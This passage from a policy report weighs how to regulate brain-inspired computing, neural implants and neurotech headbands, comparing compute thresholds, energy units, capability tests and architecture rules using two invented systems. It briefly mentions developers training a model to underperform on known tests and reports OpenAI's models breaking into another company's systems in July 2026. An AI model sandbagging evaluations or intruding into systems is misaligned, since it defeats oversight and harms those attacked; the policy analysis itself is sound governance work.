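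If the move succeeds, an implant's decoder will still be called "high-risk", but most of the AI Act's duties will no longer apply to it directly, so someone will have to write equivalents into device law. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warns that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from testing, but a gap between the old duties and the new ones is a real possibility. Gilbert, an expert interviewed by Medical Device Network, supports the move but says it is uncertain whether device law will take over all the AI requirements. He says human oversight in particular shouldn't be left unresolved.

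Some scholars want to stop basing the headband's rules on the type of data it collects. In *We're at neurotechnology's regulatory frontier*, Pintarelli argues for regulating by impact, meaning whether a system can produce sensitive inferences about someone's mental state. This would treat the headband, the wristband and the typing software alike and remove most of the differences between the states' rules. But it would give companies less certainty, because it is easier to establish that a sensor touches the scalp than that a score is "sensitive".

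The OECD's *Brain‑computer interfaces and the governance system* finds few rules written specifically for these interfaces and a fragmented set of general ones. It recommends softer tools, such as technical standards and companies' own governance. Standards would reduce duplicated assessments, because one test could count under two laws. Companies' own governance is less promising for cheap headbands, since a manufacturer that sells customers' data has little reason to restrain itself.

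### What a second set of rules costs

Adding AI safety duties to a product that already has a regulator costs money and time. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that removing the double assessment for machinery saves a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year, and says device makers still face the same kind of overlap. DIGITALEUROPE is a trade association that lobbied for the machinery change, so the figure is best treated as an upper limit.

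If a start-up paid that much and sold 200 implants in its first year, the cost would be €3,000 per patient. A company that paid the same for AI safety work on 20,000 headbands would spend €30 per customer.

Delay may matter more than money to people with ALS, many of whom live only a few years after diagnosis. At 9.5 hours of use a day, someone like Harrell would lose about 1,700 hours of conversation and work in a six-month wait.

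The benefit of a separate AI safety review depends on what the device regulator misses. It misses fairly little about the implant, because device law already requires evidence that the implant is safe and works. The regulator may examine the language model less closely, and a company could raise its accuracy score by installing a stronger model that predicts more of each sentence. The output would look better but contain less of what the user meant. A device assessor could check for this by measuring how often the language model overrides the decoder and how often users then correct the result. Adding these measurements to the existing review would cost much less than a separate review.

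Nobody has to check that the headband's concentration score actually measures concentration before the headband is sold. This matters far more when an employer uses the score to decide whom to promote than when a customer uses it to meditate. The AI Act already classifies software for promotion decisions as high-risk, whatever data it uses, so much of this gap will close in Europe in December 2027 without a special rule for brain signals. The US has no federal equivalent, and a state law that requires only the wearer's consent would not ensure that the score is tested.

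## Ways to extend oversight

Existing rules cover some brain-related technologies twice and others hardly at all. The table compares eight cases on what the rules cover, what the risk is, what a rule could measure and who could enforce it.

| Case | Covered now? | Main risk | What a rule could measure | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip that only runs finished models (NorthPole) | Yes, through the model | Whatever the model can do | The model's training compute and abilities | AI regulators, through the model's developer |
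| Chip that learns in use (Loihi 2) | By use in the EU, and by export controls | Behaviour that changes after testing | Repeated test results, size of weight changes | Product regulators and export officials |
| Animal-brain emulation | Mostly exempt as research | Low, but others may reuse its parts | Performance on a chosen task | Universities and funders |
| Human emulation | Poorly | Copying and misuse, harm to the emulation | Consent, abilities, fidelity | Inspectors, before the scan |
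| Brain-derived algorithm | Not until someone trains a model with it | Capable models become cheaper to train | Savings in data or computation, after a large test | Funders, in part |
| Living neural computer | By use in the EU | Ignoring donors' wishes, possible sentience later | How much the neurons contribute | Ethics committees, rental companies |
| Implant with an AI decoder | Yes, under two laws in Europe | Wrong words, loss of privacy | Errors and corrections in daily use | Medical-device regulators |
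| Consumer headband | Partly | Misused data, meaningless scores | Data flows and accuracy | Privacy and consumer regulators |

Oversight is easiest to extend to implants because a device regulator already examines them before sale. Brain-derived algorithms are the hardest to oversee, even though they could matter far more to AI safety than any brain-sensing headband.

### Two invented systems

A good rule should catch systems that could do serious harm and leave harmless ones alone. Two invented systems help to test this.

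The spiking model is a language model that a company trained from scratch on neuromorphic hardware, using 5 × 10²⁴ integer additions. It writes software and plans experiments as well as the best conventional models, and the company sells access to it. At the maximum rated speed of SpiNNcloud's hardware, the training would take just over six months.

The mouse simulation belongs to a university, which built it from a connectome and runs it on ordinary GPUs. Suppose that simulating one second of brain activity takes 10¹⁶ FLOP. To fit the unknown synapse strengths to recordings, the team runs 1,000 copies in real time for 12 days:

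1,000 × 12 × 86,400 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The finished simulation can do little except guide a virtual mouse through a maze. But its training compute is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and twice that of the spiking model, so a rule based only on training compute would misclassify both systems.

### The case against counting computation

Critics objected to compute thresholds long before anyone applied the argument to brain-inspired hardware. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) contrasts them with medical thresholds for low birth weight, where good evidence links the measurement directly to harm. In AI, the link has two uncertain steps, from computation to ability and from ability to risk. Better data and fine-tuning can raise a model's ability with little extra computation, and risk also depends on who uses the model and for what.

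Cohere's examples include Falcon, a model with 180 billion parameters that performed worse than a Llama model with 8 billion. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is between the models' sizes, and a developer can train a small model on much more data. Cohere also sells language models, so it has an interest in which models legislators regulate.

Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* compares compute thresholds to US bank regulation, which gets stricter as banks get bigger. That works tolerably well because banks want to grow, whereas AI developers would try to reduce computation even without regulation because it costs money. If legislators keep raising the threshold to match the largest models, smaller companies will soon build equally capable models below it, but if they leave it alone, it will eventually cover much of the industry. The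 essay recommends technical standards and amendments to existing law instead, partly because advanced AI had not yet done much obvious harm. That reason is weaker now because OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of the criticism but argue that the alternatives are worse as a first filter, since a capability test can't be run until the model exists. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, which creates records that an outsider could check, and that high training costs keep academics and small firms below the threshold.

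The argument about cost is weaker than it was. An H100 GPU performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If it achieves 40% of that, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, so a large research grant could pay for the mouse simulation.

The figures are also hard to check in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that all three jurisdictions it compares rely on what developers report and have no independent technical way to verify it. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that thresholds for training compute don't govern what happens after a model is trained.

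*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a compromise in which regulators keep compute as the main trigger and use capability tests to decide when to move the threshold. That could work well for conventional models, because there are many to test. It would work less well for the first capable spiking model, because regulators could not have learned from earlier ones how much computation is dangerous.

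### Would another unit help?

Legislators could keep a threshold but count something other than FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with a broader unit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have developers report either the equivalent number of 16-bit floating-point operations or the number of operations in whatever format the chip uses, whichever is higher.

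If an 8-bit addition counts as half a 16-bit operation, the spiking model's totals are 2.5 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴, and the company has to report 5 × 10²⁴. This closes the gap for integer arithmetic, as California's wording does.

A company could still lower its total by choosing a favorable definition of "one operation". If a chip adds 64 weights with a single instruction and the company counts instructions, the total falls to about 8 × 10²². A regulator could prevent that by counting every weight that a spike activates. Operations are harder to count on chips with physical neuron circuits, because electric currents add up in a wire without separate steps.

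A threshold based on energy would work for any machine, including one with analogue circuits, and an inspector could check energy use with a meter. At 700 watts per GPU, the 7 million GPU-hours come to about 4.9 gigawatt-hours. But a neuromorphic machine that did the same training with a tenth of the energy would use 0.49 gigawatt-hours and could fall below the threshold. A company could also stay below it by dividing the training between several sites or leaving cooling out of the reported total.

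A third option is "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. If the spiking model performs as well as a conventional model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the regulator treats it as if it had used that much. This would cover the model, but the company couldn't know the result before training because someone has to measure the model's performance first. There is also no agreed method for the calculation.

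Without such an adjustment, a better unit doesn't solve the problem. Even with every operation counted correctly, the spiking model is still at half the European threshold and the mouse simulation is above it.

### Leaving the rules alone

The best argument for changing nothing is that EU law can already treat both systems correctly. The spiking model generates language and rivals the most advanced models, so the European Commission could designate it as posing systemic risk. The mouse simulation is exempt while the university uses it only for research. Even without that exemption, the threshold wouldn't apply, because the simulation isn't a general-purpose model.

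But the Commission has to find out about the spiking model before it can act. California has no designation route, and the model's training compute is only a twentieth of the state's threshold.

The European route also depends heavily on human language. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the developer of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, should have to assess and reduce the danger of misuse. The Act lists biological sequences among the types of input that the Commission should consider when designating a model. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and its guidelines associate generality with human language, which ESM3 doesn't use.

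Qureshi and colleagues also say that the smallest version of ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters, took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 771 billion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, it would have taken

6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (7.71 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The published figure is about 165 times higher and probably belongs to the largest, 98-billion-parameter version. If so, the small version, which anyone can download, falls below even the Commission's 10²³ FLOP guideline for general-purpose models. That would strengthen their main point, since computation would be a worse guide to this model than they suggest.

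New initiatives seem unlikely to fill the gap soon. No government or AI safety institute appears to have proposed safety rules specifically for brain-inspired computing in 2026. The White House and some leading AI companies released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the White House also has an accord with six leading developers, who may be allowed to set up their own standards body. Companies that build conventional models have little reason to start with standards for spiking models.

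In Britain, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has argued that a new law is unnecessary because copyright already makes it illegal to develop "a frontier large language model based on the transformer architecture". *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) notes that no country has a law specifically on superintelligence. Narayan's description does not cover a spiking model with a different design, although copyright would hinder that model just as much if its developer trained it on protected text.

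International scientific work has a similar focus. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) focuses on general-purpose AI and excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. This scope would include a capable spiking model but leave out most of today's neuromorphic devices.

### Testing what a system can do

An architecture-neutral rule would apply the same duties to any system with a dangerous ability, regardless of what it is made of or how much computation went into it. The spiking model uses language, so an evaluator can easily test it on the same tasks as a chatbot, such as finding a weakness in a computer network.

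Systems without language need a different kind of test, in which the evaluator chooses a harmful task, translates it into inputs the system accepts, and compares the outputs with known answers. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to models that work on genetic sequences. One of its tests checks whether a model ranks variants in the same order as laboratory experiments did.

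Suppose the laboratory ranks five variants 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The differences between the ranks are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 4. The rank correlation is

1 − (6 × 4) ÷ (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.8,

where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A real test needs far more than five variants, because a model could easily get this score by luck.

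A high score can also be misleading when the task is too easy. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that simple statistics, such as sequence length, are enough to solve some biological benchmarks. The evaluator should therefore test a crude method on the same task. If ranking the variants by length scores 0.75, the model's 0.8 is not very impressive.

An evaluator might worry that somebody could use the mouse simulation to steer a drone. To test this, the evaluator would feed images from a simulated drone to the visual neurons, turn the activity of the movement neurons into steering commands, and count how many courses the drone completed. As with living neurons, the evaluator would repeat the test with the neurons' signals replaced by noise. If the drone completes 30% of courses with the simulation, 28% with noise and 95% with a small conventional controller, the simulation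 adds almost nothing, and nobody building a weapon would choose it over the controller.

A capability trigger therefore covers the spiking model but not the mouse simulation, based on what each can do. The main objection is that tests are slow and expensive, and can show that a system has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. A developer could also train a model to do badly on a known test. Participants at a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) said that testing already lags behind the development of leading models.

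A company may be able to use a cryptographic method called a "zero-knowledge proof" to show that its model got a certain score without revealing the weights. But the proof applies to a fixed model, so a chip that kept learning would need a new proof after each significant change.

### Who would run the tests

Developers know their systems best but have an interest in passing the tests. People from an AI company, two universities, a biosecurity organisation and an AI safety organisation worked on the genetic tests. Testing the mouse simulation would need a similar group, with neuroscientists in place of virologists. A government institute could coordinate the work, but it would probably have to borrow most of the experts from other organisations.

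Doing this for every simulation in every laboratory would make little sense, because neuroscience is as dispersed as the development of biological tools. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* observes that a handful of companies produce the leading language models, while many research groups in different countries produce biological tools.

Expert screening is a cheaper first step. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues prefer assessments based on published research and conversations with the people involved. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* screened 57 advanced tools and rated 13 "red" (high concern) and 15 "amber" (should be reviewed individually). Just over half needed neither label. RAND is now building a service that will search for new tools automatically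 and let developers estimate the risk of their own tools.

Experts could do the same for brain-inspired systems by asking a few questions, such as whether a system generates language or code, whether it can control equipment, and whether it does anything better than ordinary software. The university could answer that its simulation doesn't generate language or code, controls only a virtual mouse, and does nothing better than ordinary software.

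The result also needs legal force. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission could recognise models that do many different tasks within one specialised field as general-purpose. This would help with ESM3, but it could unintentionally cover the mouse simulation too. If predicting vision, movement and sleep counted as many tasks within neuroscience, the simulation might be classed as a general-purpose model. Its training compute would then create a presumption of systemic risk, leaving the research exemption as its only protection.

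Qureshi and colleagues also suggest that the EU could amend the Act to let the Commission designate a dangerous model whether or not it was general-purpose, which would avoid this problem. The mouse simulation would stay outside unless it turned out to be dangerous, and a capable human emulation could be brought in. They acknowledge that an amendment would take a long time.

### Rules for particular architectures

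Kashif and colleagues want regulators to consider a system's architecture as well as its function. They recommend classifying architectures by how easy they are to govern, for example by whether the weights are fixed, change continuously or exist only as physical states in a circuit. Each class would get its own kind of risk assessment.

They also want manufacturers to build oversight into the hardware. A chip could have a protected area for audit logs, a way to trace what it learned across many devices, or a fixed limit on the energy it can use. They recommend coordinating these rules internationally, through bodies such as the OECD, and including countries that have had little say in past standards.

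The argument for this policy is strongest for devices that learn, because these devices need repeated tests and investigators can't read a log unless the manufacturer has built one in. The energy limit is less useful. It might stop someone from running a large model on a small sensor, but the same limit allows more computation every year as chips improve.

A system can be easy to inspect and still be dangerous, which is a deeper problem with the classification. The spiking model belongs in the easiest class if the company fixes its weights after training. The mouse simulation threatens nobody, but it could end up in a harder class if its synapses change as it runs. A rule covering everything trained on neuromorphic hardware would include the spiking model and exclude a simulation on GPUs, but it would also include every gesture-recognising camera trained on that hardware.

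Kashif and colleagues themselves say such rules might burden neuromorphic manufacturers, which make chips in small numbers and already have high design costs. If each country required its own certification, there would probably be fewer suppliers and higher prices, and the low-power chips that governments want would take longer to arrive. Architecture is therefore more useful for deciding how to test a system than whether to test it.

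### Conditions on brain research

Conditions on funding and publication could take effect before anyone trains a dangerous model. MIRI's draft treaty, the most far-reaching such proposal, would restrict research that greatly reduces the computation needed for advanced AI. Its notes list connectomics and "brain-inspired AI" among the fields it might cover if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. MIRI suggests that governments start with publication and funding, because most researchers want to keep their jobs and obey the law. The treaty would also restrict the design of more efficient AI chips, which would affect neuromorphic engineers directly.

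The drafters argue that limiting computation alone can't work for long. They estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, and that the transformer delivered roughly two years of progress at once. An approach other than today's deep learning might need far less computation.

The treaty would not restrict research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis. The draft prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that the treaty's technical body could authorise some specialised training, for instance for medicine. Both invented systems exceed the limit, so the university would need special permission for the mouse simulation.

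Hardware monitoring under the treaty might still miss a neuromorphic machine. The monitoring applies to clusters with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which have a total processing performance of about 253,000. Intel's Hala Point scores about 160,000, even on the company's more generous rating. At one byte each, its 128 billion synapses would need about 128 gigabytes, a tenth of the memory limit. At its rated speed, the machine could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 19 months. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), who presented the proposal again in July, acknowledge that new development methods could make the treaty less effective and that the political will to adopt it doesn't yet exist.

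Without a treaty, ordinary funding conditions would handle both systems badly. The university depends on grants, so it would have to fill in the forms. The company might never apply for a grant, and it could take its learning rule from someone else's paper. Requiring only early notice of a large reduction in the data or computation needed would be much easier on the university, but it still wouldn't cover the company.

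### A standing link between regulators

The least intrusive policy would be to form a permanent group that brings together officials responsible for AI, medical devices, personal data, export controls and research funding. None of them sees every case. An export official may learn about a large neuromorphic machine long before an AI regulator does, and a research funder may be the first to hear of a new learning method.

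The group could keep a shared list of systems worth watching and decide who should examine each one. In the EU, it could also pass information to the scientific panel that alerts the Commission to models below the threshold, which would help the Commission notice the spiking model. For the mouse simulation, a conversation with the university would probably be enough.

A group linking regulators might only talk, like the Human Brain Project's working group, which had no reported power to stop anything. It would be more useful if its members had to respond to referrals within a fixed time and someone were responsible for looking for new systems between meetings.

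Of the five policies, only capability testing would both cover the spiking model and exempt the mouse simulation based on what each can do. Someone would first have to find the spiking model, and the regulators' group would help with that. Leaving the rules unchanged would give the same result in Europe if the Commission happens to notice the model in time.

### What extension would cost

Much of the harm from a badly designed rule would fall on medical research, because the laboratories that map brains and model circuits also study epilepsy and dementia. Suppose a funder has 1,000 neuroscience grants and each safety review takes 40 hours. Reviewing every grant would take 40,000 hours, or more than 20 people working full time for a year. Reviewing only the ten projects that aim to reproduce human learning in a computer would take 400 hours.

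Regulators also have limited attention. Cohere worries that compute thresholds draw people who work on safety away from existing problems. This concern applies more strongly to brain-inspired computing, where a regulator could spend months defining what counts as a neuron while conventional models cause incidents.

Strict regulation may also move research abroad, since several countries already have large neuromorphic machines. If one country restricted work on learning rules, its scientists could lose their projects while its companies kept reading papers published elsewhere. Capability tests are less vulnerable to this problem because a country can apply them to any model sold to its residents, wherever the developer trained it.

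Waiting has costs as well. If the computation needed for a given ability really falls to a third each year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP when legislators begin work will take

10²⁵ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP

three years later, when their law might come into force. By then, far more companies and universities could afford to train such a model.

Preventing a dangerous model from being trained is also easier than controlling it afterwards. MIRI's draft treaty concentrates on training because controlling what people do with existing models would take much more intrusive monitoring. If the company behind the spiking model had published the weights before anyone tested the model, a regulator could still fine the company but could not recover the copies.
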